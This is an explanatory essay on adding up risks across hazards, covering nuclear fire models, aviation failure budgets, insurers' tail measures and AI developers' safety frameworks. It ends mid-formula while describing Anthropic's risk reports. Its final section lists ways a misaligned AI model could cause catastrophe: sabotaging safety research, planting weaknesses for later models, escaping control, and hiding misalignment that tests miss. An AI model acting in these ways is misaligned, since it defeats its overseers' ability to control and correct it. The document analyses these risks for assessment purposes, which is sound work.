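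Drouin and colleagues explain why risk estimates are much more cautious for some hazards than for others. Engineers have refined their models of internal faults for decades. To model a fire, however, they need to know where thousands of cables run. Because tracing cables is expensive, they often assume that a fire disables any system whose cables they haven't located. The IAEA adds that analysts in a less mature field may deliberately overestimate risks to compensate for what they don't know.

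Saunders and Burns (2014) estimated the effect of cautious assumptions in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* by relaxing them one at a time in the fire models of three US nuclear plants. The table shows the resulting change in the frequency of core damage from fire.

| Assumption relaxed | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from burning equipment | −69% | −72% | −34% |
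| Treatment of electrical cabinets | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Fires keep growing despite the fire brigade | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| Damaged circuits set off equipment | −41% | −22% | −30% |
| How often fires start | −21% | −25% | −21% |
| Weak control of flammable materials | −3% | −11% | −7% |

The reductions for plant A add up to more than 260%, so they must overlap. Even so, a single assumption could change the ranking of hazards. If a more realistic model cut the fire figure at EPRI's first pilot plant by 72%, to about 15 per million years, internal faults would replace fire as the plant's largest risk.

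Saunders and Burns worked for an engineering consultancy that had developed the alternative treatment of electrical cabinets, a method the NRC had declined to endorse. Their smaller figure for heat was also an assumption, made while the NRC was still testing burning cabinets. One correction they report raised the estimated risk, because later tests did not support official guidance that had let analysts halve the chance of certain circuit failures. The fire models were probably too cautious overall, but not in every part.

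### What a cautious part hides

Exaggerating one hazard makes everything else look less important. At EPRI's second pilot plant, engineers wanted to prioritise training on the operator actions that mattered most. For each action, they calculated how many times higher the core damage frequency would be if operators always failed to perform it, and they treated the action as critical if this multiple was above 2.

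One such action is refilling a water tank after a pipe bursts in a steam generator. The multiple was 4.11 in the model of internal faults and 1 for the other hazards, where the action makes no difference. Internal faults made up 22% of the plant's total of 98 per million years, so the overall multiple was 0.22 × 4.11 + 0.78 × 1, or 1.7, and the action did not count as critical. If caution about the other hazards had inflated the total by 30 per million years, the correct multiple would be 2. The estimate for fire alone was 35.5 per million years, and the engineers labelled it "conservative". They added a second rule, under which any action with a multiple above 4 for a single hazard also counts as critical, and this put refilling the tank on the list.

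Cautious assumptions can also hide the effect of a change. Suppose nobody has traced a backup pump's cables, so analysts assume that the pump always fails in a fire. Their model will then show no increase in fire risk when the pump is removed for repair, even though it might have prevented an accident. The model overstates the baseline risk and so understates the increase. The IAEA warns that cautious assumptions can shrink estimated changes in risk, which matters because US regulators judge many requests from plants partly by the change in risk.

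An overcautious safety analysis can add risk at a nuclear plant. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide from the UK nuclear industry's Safety Directors Forum, gives the example of an exaggerated accident analysis that leads to extra inspections. Each inspection exposes the inspectors to radiation to prevent an accident that may be much less likely than the analysis suggests. The guide recommends using best estimates in probabilistic work and clearly recording every assumption that is cautious or optimistic.

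Nobody in this debate proposes to stop adding the risks from different hazards. Drouin and colleagues call the addition mathematically correct, but advise engineers to give decision-makers the separate results alongside the total. In EPRI's procedure, analysts first identify the decision the total will inform. They then find the largest contributors, refine the ones that could change the decision, and record how realistic and how uncertain each hazard's model is. At the second pilot plant, they recorded that the earthquake model was realistic but highly uncertain, while the fire model was cautious but only moderately uncertain, a difference that a single total would not have shown.

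Sometimes this scrutiny does not change the decision. At the first pilot plant, engineers using only the model of internal faults estimated that a faulty valve had raised the probability of core damage by 2 in a million. Adding fire and the other hazards brought the estimated increase to 60 in a million, above the threshold of 10 in a million at which the NRC gives a more serious rating. The engineers looked for excess caution in the fire model, but found that only a large and expensive study might change the rating. They concluded that adding the hazards had not distorted the decision.

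Canada's regulator advises investigating the cautious bias in a total that exceeds a safety goal before drawing conclusions from it. This is sensible but one-sided, because a plant that re-examines its model only when the total is too high will tend to remove the cautious errors and leave the optimistic ones, such as an overlooked state-of-knowledge correlation.

### Sites with several reactors

Adding the totals for neighbouring reactors can count one accident several times. Suppose a site has four reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10 per million years, and 4 of those 10 come from events such as earthquakes that damage all four at once. The sum is 40, but the site would have only 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 accidents per million years, including 4 much worse ones that damage all four reactors. Engineers at Pickering in Canada avoided this by sorting the cut sets into those that affect one,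 two or four reactors before adding them, according to the IAEA.

NRC staff have studied a site with two reactors, their spent fuel pools and a dry storage facility. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that earthquakes caused more than half of the modeled accidents that damaged both reactors. The team lacked the time and money to calculate the site's total risk, so it chose one "worst case" in which both reactors and the pools release radioactivity.

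The team chose an earthquake of intermediate strength, after which the reactors and the pools would need the same portable pumps, water and staff at about the same time. In the strongest earthquakes, nobody could save the pools, and after weaker ones the operators would have days to act. The combinations of releases the team analysed would occur only about 0.03 times per million years in total. These combinations contributed much less to risk than a single reactor's ordinary accidents, even though their consequences were larger. The study covered only some of the possible combined accidents, but it shows that a worst case may be a poor guide to the total risk.

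### Aviation's risk budget

Aircraft designers work in the opposite direction, starting with an acceptable total and dividing it up. Each failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains this limit in its guidance on rule 25.1309. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of aircraft systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that total.

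The agency describes the number 100 as arbitrary. Choosing a number was practical because nobody could have checked the overall target until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft together. With a fixed share of that target, the team designing the brakes can work to its own limit without knowing what the team designing the rudder has found.

Aviation engineers add upper bounds by design. If an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and the probability of each is within its limit, the total risk meets the target, whether or not the failures are independent. If most of the probabilities are far below their limits, the aircraft is safer than the target requires. But the method depends on the assumed maximum of 100. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk even though every system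 had passed.

A fixed limit per item also reverses the effect of splitting, because a designer who divides one failure into two gets twice the allowance. If an AI developer divided a 0.5% threshold equally among eight pathways, each would get 0.0625%. The developer would have to settle the list of pathways first, so that nobody could increase the total allowance by adding more.

### Doubt about the safety argument

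Testing cannot confirm a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% limit is about 3/*n* per hour, so confirmation would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. For complex designs, regulators therefore accept evidence that the manufacturer designed and checked the system thoroughly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), point out that arguments from such evidence are occasionally wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

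They propose including this possibility in the risk. Suppose engineers claim that the chance of a catastrophic failure on each flight is at most *q*, and are confident in the claim with probability *p*. If the claim is wrong, the chance is at most some higher figure *Q*. The probability of a catastrophe on the next flight is then at most

*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *Q*

With a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence and a *Q* of one in 1,000, the result is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claim to one in a trillion would barely change the result, while raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut it to about one in a million. The result is a worst-case bound, and it depends heavily on *Q*, a matter of judgement. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on how often safety claims have proved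 wrong, and by how much.

Reaching 99% confidence is also harder than it sounds, because a safety argument usually depends on many claims. For example, the designers must have listed every failure, the tests must represent real flights, and the software must match its specification. If the conclusion needs ten such claims and the engineers are 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. This limit comes from adding the ten 1% doubts, a rule called the *sum of doubts*, which is the union bound applied to claims instead of accidents. The chance is 9.6% if the doubts are independent, and 1% if the claims are all true or all false together.

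Raising the doubt from 1% to 10% raises the bound in the example from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. To keep the overall doubt at 1% without knowing how the claims are related, the engineers would have to be 99.9% sure of each. A second argument for the same conclusion can help if it does not rely on the same claims.

Safe operation also reduces the doubt, but slowly. Bishop and colleagues give the example of engineers who are 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The system would have to complete about 1,000 uses without failing before the engineers could put the chance of failure on the next use below one in 10,000.

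## How insurers total extreme losses

An insurer estimates the mean of its total yearly losses to set prices. It also estimates a total that those losses will almost never exceed, to decide how much money to hold in case of a terrible year.

### One total for the price, another for the capital

Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 companies. Each policy pays $1 million if the company's AI system fails badly, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The mean total payout is 1,000 × 1% × $1 million, or $10 million a year. The sum of the worst cases is $1 billion, which the insurer would pay if all 1,000 companies claimed in the same year.

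If the failures are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to ten, and the 99.5th percentile of the total is $19 million. An insurer's *capital* is the money it holds to survive bad years. Premiums cover the first $10 million, so investors must provide the other $9 million. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the insurer must charge $10 million for the average claims plus $0.9 million, called a *loading*, for the use of the capital. That comes to $10,900 per customer, before running costs.

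An insurer that set prices by adding up its customers' worst-case losses would charge each customer $1 million for a policy that pays at most $1 million, and nobody would buy it. If the overpricing is less extreme, customers who know that their systems are sound leave first, which raises the average claim among those who stay.

Suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and that every claim comes from a failure of that model. Each company still has a 1% chance of a claim, so the mean is still $10 million. But there is now a 1% chance that they all claim at once, so the 99.5th percentile is $1 billion. Investors have to provide $990 million, which raises the loading to $99 million and the price to $109,000 per customer. The policy is ten times as expensive as it would be if the claims were independent, entirely because investors have to provide more capital.

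The two kinds of total can differ by a factor of more than 100. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a major volcanic eruption with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. It estimated that the eruption would cost the world economy $1.6 trillion over five years if it happened, but that the expected loss, which accounts for how unlikely the eruption was, was only $14 billion.

### Three ways to measure a very bad year

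*Value at risk* is a percentile of the loss. *A Practical Approach to Quantitative Model Risk Assessment* (Bernard, Kazzi and Vanduffel, 2023) describes it as the capital an insurer needs to stay solvent over a given period at a given confidence level. At 99.5%, the insurer expects its annual loss to exceed this amount in no more than one year in 200.

*Tail value at risk* is the average loss in the years beyond that percentile. Suppose the shared model has a 0.4% chance of failing for all 1,000 customers, and each customer also has a 0.6% chance of an unrelated failure. The mean is still about $10 million. The 99.5% value at risk is $15 million, less than when all the failures were independent, because the shared failure is too rare to affect it. The tail value at risk is about $803 million, because everyone claims in four-fifths of the worst 0.5% of years.

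*Probable maximum loss* is an older term from property insurance for the largest loss an insurer thinks a building or portfolio could plausibly suffer. Insurers have defined it in various ways, but those who use catastrophe models usually attach a return period to it. The "1-in-100" probable maximum loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year, so it is the same as the 99% value at risk.

Insurers read these figures from an *exceedance curve*, which shows the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. One curve covers the largest single event in a year, and another covers the year's total. For example, out of ten equally likely years, one might have two storms costing $50 million and $30 million, another might have one storm costing $60 million, and the other eight might have none. The loss reached in one year out of ten is then $60 million for the largest event and $80 million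 for the year's total. A company that quotes a "1-in-10 loss" therefore has to say which curve it used.

Adding the probable maximum losses of separate portfolios usually gives a total that is much less likely than the probability stated for each loss. Suppose a hurricane portfolio and an earthquake portfolio each have a 1% chance of losing $100 million in any year and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 1-in-100 loss of $100 million, but if the two are independent, they lose $200 million together only once in 10,000 years on average. The combined 1-in-100 loss is still $100 million. To find it, an insurer simulates many years, adds the two portfolios' losses within each year, and takes the 99th percentile of the yearly totals.

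In *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Lloyd's requires its syndicates, the groups that underwrite policies in the market, to submit the output of their natural-catastrophe models as well as summary figures. They also report a mean and a 99.5th percentile for catastrophe claims. The form adds the risk categories, subtracts a credit for diversification and shows a "diversified total", so a reader can see how much the total is reduced by assuming that the categories won't all produce large losses at once.

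Lloyd's also requires syndicates with their own models to keep total claims at the 99.8th percentile to no more than 135% of those at the 99.5th. The insurer with the 0.4% chance of a shared failure would break this rule, since its losses jump from $15 million at the 99.5th percentile to $1 billion at the 99.8th. If the chance were 0.1%, the failure would be too rare to affect either figure.

### When the sum is a safe limit

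Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out conditions for a sensible measure of risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). One of them, *subadditivity*, concerns sums. If *R* is the measure and *X* and *Y* are two losses, then

*R*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *R*(*X*) + *R*(*Y*)

One rule for risk measures is that the risk of two portfolios together can never be more than the sum of their separate risks. If a measure broke this rule, an insurer could reduce its required capital by splitting itself into two companies, even though the losses would be the same.

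The mean, the absolute maximum and tail value at risk all meet the condition, and for the mean the two sides are always equal. Value at risk does not, as the two independent 4% chances of losing 100 showed, and neither does any probable maximum loss defined as a percentile. For those two losses, the 95% tail value at risk is 80 each and about 103 together, so the sum of 160 is too high but errs on the side of caution. An assessor who wants to add cautious figures for several pathways without knowing how they are related can therefore add tail values at risk, but not percentiles.

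### The Solvency II formula

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. Insurers without an approved model of their own use a standard formula. They calculate the capital needed for each type of risk, called a module, and combine the results:

total = √ΣΣρᵢⱼ*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ

Here *S*ᵢ is the capital for module *i*, and ρᵢⱼ (rho) is the correlation the rules assign to modules *i* and *j*. The double sum covers every pair of modules, including each module paired with itself, where the correlation is 1.

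Suppose three modules each need 100 and every pair has a correlation of 0.25. Each module paired with itself contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000, which adds up to 30,000. The six ordered pairs of different modules each contribute 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500, which adds another 15,000. The square root of 45,000 is about 212, so the insurer needs 212 instead of 300. With a correlation of zero it would need 173, and with a correlation of 1 it would need the full 300. Gaylor and Chen's limit for cancer risks combines its margins as if their correlation were zero.

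The formula is exact if the losses follow a joint normal distribution and the insurer measures each *S* from the mean. The main objection is that a single correlation describes how losses move together on average, while the capital an insurer needs depends on the few worst years. The same problem affected the *Gaussian copula*, a formula that links losses as if they came from a joint normal distribution. Investors used it to price credit derivatives before 2008 and lost heavily, and Bernard and colleagues count excessive reliance on it among the causes of the financial crisis.

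The error can be large even if the correlation is right. For example, the three modules might vary independently in ordinary years, with a standard deviation of about 15, but face a 0.6% chance each year of a shared disaster that adds about 115 to the loss on every module. Each module alone still needs 100, and the correlation between each pair is still 0.25. But the 99.5th percentile of the total is about 319, which is about 50% more than the formula's 212 and also more than the simple sum of 300.

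In the normal model with a correlation of 0.25, if one module exceeds its 1-in-200 loss, there is about a 3% chance that another given module does too. In the version with a shared disaster, the chance is about 83%. Past data usually wouldn't reveal the difference, because an insurer with 50 years of records would have a 74% chance of never having seen the disaster. In that case, it would conclude that the modules were unrelated and needed only 173.

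### The worst total when the dependence is unknown

Many practitioners long assumed that the value at risk of a total could be no higher than the sum of the separate values at risk, which is what it equals when all the losses rise and fall together. *Model Risk Management*, by Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard, reports that practitioners were surprised to discover it could be higher, and that the discovery led to a rethinking of basic regulatory recommendations.

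Suppose two losses are each equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 in the worst 1% of years, and lower in all other years. The 99th percentile marks the start of this tail, so it is 10 for each loss, and the two percentiles add up to 20. If the losses rise together, the totals in the tail are 20, 40 and 60, and the 99th percentile of the total is also 20. But if a loss of 30 on one always comes with a loss of 10 on the other, every total in the tail is 40, so the 99th percentile of the total doubles to 40. It can't go higher, because the average total in the tail is 40 however the losses are paired, and the tail can't start above its average.

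The sum of the separate tail values at risk is therefore an upper limit on the value at risk of the total, however the risks depend on each other. For larger problems, Puccetti, Rüschendorf and Embrechts developed the *rearrangement algorithm*. It puts the worst outcomes in a table with one column for each risk, then repeatedly reorders each column so that its largest losses line up with the smallest totals of the other columns. When the row totals are as even as possible, the smallest total is close to the worst possible value at risk.

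The 99th percentile of a total loss can vary widely depending on how the individual losses are related. For example, suppose eight losses each have a chance of 1/(1 + *x*)² of exceeding *x*, a heavy-tailed pattern common in models of large losses. The 99th percentile of each is 9, and these sum to 72, but the 99th percentile of the total can be anywhere from 9 to about 142. The separate tail values at risk add up to 152, which is only slightly above that maximum and much easier to calculate.

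Tail averages also give a tighter limit for the eight lognormal pathways to an AI catastrophe, whose 95th percentiles add up to 0.8%. Each pathway has a 95% tail value at risk of about 0.215%, so the limit falls from 2.6% to their sum, 1.72%. The exact worst case is about 1.67%. An assessor who assumes nothing about how the pathways depend on each other can therefore support a figure about twice the 0.8% sum, provided the eight distributions are right.

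Partial knowledge can narrow such ranges. Bernard and colleagues report that treating some groups of risks as independent of one another tightens the limits considerably. Evidence that losses tend to rise together raises the lower limit, because it rules out cases where losses offset each other, but it does little to reduce the upper limit. In an AI assessment, a shared model is evidence that losses tend to rise together.

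Few insurers seem to use these methods routinely. According to Bernard and colleagues, the most common way to assess the risk of error in a model is to score features such as its complexity and its users' expertise, then add the scores. They object that a company can improve its score by simplifying the model without making it more accurate.

### Insuring AI in 2025 and 2026

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest, but other sources describe the same trend. AllMind AI, a news aggregator, reports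 that large US insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude many AI liabilities. It attributes to the broker Aon the claim that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, and adds that they could not absorb thousands of claims at once.

An exclusion removes a pathway from the insurer's total, but the customer still faces the loss. Many older policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may be covering it without having charged for it. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, and Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells models of cyber losses, expect them to respond in the same ways. Their paper, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, predicts that insurers will exclude AI from most ordinary property and liability policies, confirm cover in cyber and specialist ones, and consider separate AI policies for new risks.

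Some insurers already offer such cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, describes AI cover added to existing policies, usually with a lower limit called a *sublimit*. Other policies pay a fixed amount after a specified failure, and a few insurers have tried policies devoted to AI. With sublimits and fixed payments, an insurer knows the most it can lose. The insurer in the earlier example wrote 1,000 policies that pay at most $1 million each, so it can't lose more than $1 billion, however badly the AI systems behave.

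Even when each policy has a limit, the total an insurer pays may depend on how a court counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that if one AI fault leads a firm to give bad advice to many clients, the losses could count as one claim with a single limit and deductible, or as many claims, each with its own. Suppose the policy pays up to $5 million per claim after a deductible of $200,000, and 40 clients lose $1 million each. The insurer pays $5 million if there is one claim and $32 million if there are 40. If each client loses only $100,000, the insurer pays $3.8 million for one claim and nothing for 40, because each loss is below the deductible.

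Pricing is difficult because insurers know little about their customers' AI systems. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the US think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment that applied a standard nine-part test of insurability. Generative AI failed three parts and was under strain on five more. According to CSIS, the most serious failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist.

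### What the published scenarios measure

An insurer's *accumulation* is its exposure to one cause that triggers many policies at once. To estimate it, insurers imagine a specific disaster and add up the claims they would pay on every affected policy. Lloyd's requires syndicates to do this for a list of "realistic disaster scenarios" that includes four cyber events. None of the compulsory scenarios is named for AI, but each syndicate must also report two events that represent its largest accumulations outside the list. The failure of a widely used AI model could be one of them.

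For these figures, Lloyd's asks each syndicate for a realistic forecast of the largest loss it anticipates, which may be smaller than the largest loss possible. It notes that in earlier years syndicates may have reported the most risk they were willing to take, well above what they expected to insure. Before reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), the estimated loss in most scenarios must not exceed 80% of the syndicate's capital plus planned profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30%. Several losses of 30% could add up to more than a syndicate has, but only if several disasters happened in the same year.

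Lloyd's also publishes scenarios for general information, and their headline totals are a different kind of figure. PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023) explains that the $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion. Because the average is so close to the bottom of the range, the most extreme version can have a weight of no more than about 7%. The average includes only attacks that succeed, so it does not measure how likely an attack is.

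Older research on cyber insurance shows how misleading it would be to add up such scenarios. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) lists five events in which one technology provider fails many customers, such as a long outage at a leading cloud service. Their insured losses range from $11.5 billion to $23.8 billion and add up to $90.9 billion. Yet Carrier Management (2019) reports that the same study estimated total cyber catastrophe losses at $14.6 billion in a 1-in-100 year and just over $16 billion in a 1-in-200 year. Three of the five scenarios would each exceed the 1-in-200 figure, and the sum assumes that all five happen together.

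Insurers have described possible AI losses more than they have totalled them. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriting businesses, collected 144 survey responses in mid-2025 and analysed four of its 65 AI loss scenarios. It scored each from 1 to 5 for how plausible it was and for how much of a typical policy limit it might use up, then multiplied the two average scores. The highest result was 10.72 out of 25, for bad professional advice produced by AI. That result averages over a lot of disagreement, since 58% of respondents on that scenario thought the loss might reach the full policy limit. The scores also cover only a single loss, not how many customers might claim at once. The association says they are not actuarial calculations.

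| Scenario | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a payment system (Lloyd's) | $3.5 trillion over five years | Weighted average of three severities, if the attack happens |
| The same attack at its most extreme | $16 trillion over five years | Highest severity modelled |
| Volcanic eruption (Lloyd's) | $1.6 trillion over five years | Average of three severities, if the eruption happens |
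| The same eruption | $14 billion | Mean, allowing for how unlikely it is |
| Data loss at an operating-system provider (Claims Journal) | $23.8 billion insured | Loss from one event, rarer than once in 300 years |
| All cyber catastrophes in a year (Carrier Management) | $14.6 billion insured | 99th percentile |
| Bad professional advice from AI (Lloyd's Market Association) | 10.72 out of 25 | Product of two average opinion scores |
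| Failure of a shared AI model (Laux and colleagues) | None | Description of the event only |

Regulators also combine disasters on purpose. In May 2026, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority ran a three-week exercise that put insurers through a series of simulated severe shocks, including a market downturn and a widespread cyber event. The Lloyd's Market Association describes it as a "fire drill", meant to test how firms respond rather than whether their models are right. Combining worst cases is reasonable for that purpose, because nobody uses the total as a forecast or a price.

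### Many customers, one model

In most lines of insurance, the sum of the worst cases is far too high even as an estimate of the capital an insurer needs. With 1,000 independent customers, the sum of the policy limits is $1 billion, more than 50 times the 99.5th percentile of total losses, which is $19 million. A shared AI model reduces that ratio sharply. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each year of failing for 600 of the 1,000 customers, and each customer also has a 0.4% chance of a separate failure. The mean is still about $10 million, but the 99.5th percentile rises to about $600 million. The sum of the limits is then only 1.7 times the capital the insurer needs, though still 100 times the mean.

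Laux and colleagues explain how such a failure could happen. Thousands of organisations now rely on the same handful of models, so a bad update, a successful attack or an outage could affect all of a model's users at once. Their example from 2026 is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market three days after its release and kept off until July 1. Few companies can have come to depend on it so quickly, so insured losses were probably small, but withdrawing an older model could cost much more.

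Insurers normally reduce accumulation by spreading policies across regions and industries. That works for hurricanes, because a storm in Florida doesn't damage buildings in Japan. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Asia Insurance Review reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla about portfolios that only look diverse.

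Spreading customers across AI providers should help more. If the 1,000 customers were divided equally between two providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing all its customers, the 99.5th percentile would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. With ten providers it would be $100 million. But *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. For example, two models might run on the same cloud service or share a piece of software with the same flaw.

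Some in the industry doubt that AI creates a new accumulation problem. In a presentation described in Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, specialists from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone does not create the single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers, but that it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. If they are right, the mean loss will rise, but the simple sum of extreme losses will still be a poor guide to how much capital insurers need.

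Insurers don't yet have the data to tell how many of their customers would fail together. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can reveal that a company uses a particular model, but not easily what it uses the model for. Without this data, an insurer can still hold capital equal to the sum of its policy limits, which is certain to be enough. In the example with 600 affected customers, this would require about $400 million more capital than necessary and add about $40 million a year to the price, four times the average claims.

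## How AI developers reach an overall risk rating

AI developers usually publish a risk rating as a word, such as "low", "High" or "Critical", rather than as an amount of money like an insurer's total. They test a model against a separate threshold for each kind of danger, and some of them then judge the risk as a whole. They rarely add up any numbers, so readers have to work out for themselves how the separate ratings were combined into an overall one.

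### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The first is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third is for AI systems with enough access and skill at subterfuge to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth is for systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams. This version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

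The fourth threshold is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years' progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by nine in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

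These thresholds are not probabilities of harm and have no common unit, so they cannot be added. A model could score just below all four and pass every test.

Other large developers use the same structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse and for automated AI research, and takes a more tentative approach to models that might evade human control. Keeping the thresholds separate is practical because each one triggers its own safeguards. A sum that includes cyberattacks doesn't help a developer improve its filters on biology questions. But separate thresholds can't show whether the combined risk is acceptable.

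Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anyone who measured overall risk by counting crossed thresholds could therefore get a lower count because of the new wording, even if the models had not changed.

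*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common omissions was a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated level of risk that the developer will not exceed. Without one, a developer has no limit to compare its total risk estimate with, even if the estimate is well calculated.

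The main change at Anthropic since then is that version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, requires regular *risk reports*, which cover the company's models and safeguards together and assess the overall level of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. The policy's stated aim is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", which is still a verbal standard rather than a numerical one.

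The EU's code of practice also lets developers describe risks in words. It requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk they identify, and they may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a grid that combines a word for probability with a word for impact. They must then explain why each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The code gives no rule for combining the separate risks into an overall one, so a developer can comply by adding them, taking the highest rating or making an unaided judgement.

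### Four ratings in one summary

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated four risks. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic then summarised the risks as low for each of these threats.

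The same set of individual risk ratings can fit more than one overall rating. Suppose "very low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, "low" means 0.1% to 1%, and "medium" means 1% to 10%. (This scale is illustrative, not Anthropic's.) Three risks rated "very low" and one rated "low" could add up to between 0.1% and 1.3%, so the total might be "low" or "medium".

Adding the four risks could also count some risk twice, because Anthropic defined sabotage partly by its effect on other risks. It was most concerned about cases in which a model's actions raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that chance is 2% without sabotage, and there is a 1% chance that sabotage raises it to 3%. Sabotage then adds 0.01 percentage points. If the estimate for the later catastrophe already included sabotage, it would be 2.01%, and adding another 0.01 points would count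 sabotage twice.

Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and absolute risk is what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Companies' marginal risks don't add up to the industry's total risk. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models, which together create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero, and the five add up to far less than 1%.

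In August 2026, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against these weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February assessment had listed biological weapons as a danger but had not considered these platforms as a route to harm. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but said that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

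The revision would not have changed the February summary, which already described every risk as low. But on the illustrative scale, the upper end of the total would have risen from 1.3% to 2.2%.

### How Anthropic divided the risk in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 treats one threat more systematically, which it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings. Roughly, a model is *misaligned* if its internal processing leads or could lead to behaviour that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways from such behaviour to catastrophe. Broadly, a model might interfere with safety research, plant weaknesses that help later models, escape control, or interfere with other developers or governments.

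Anthropic defines the risk *R* as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and divides it into three parts:

*R* = *R*(listed) + *R*(unlisted) + *R*(engineered)

The first part is harm through the eight pathways from misalignment that nobody intended. The second is unintended harm through any other pathway, and the third is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately built into a model. Anthropic then divides the listed part by the kind of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across many situations, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. Each kind *k* contributes a product, so

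*R*(listed) = Σ*p*ₖ*h*ₖ*u*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *h*ₖ is the expected harm if it does, and *u*ₖ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards do not prevent. Anthropic supports the calculation with words, not numbers:

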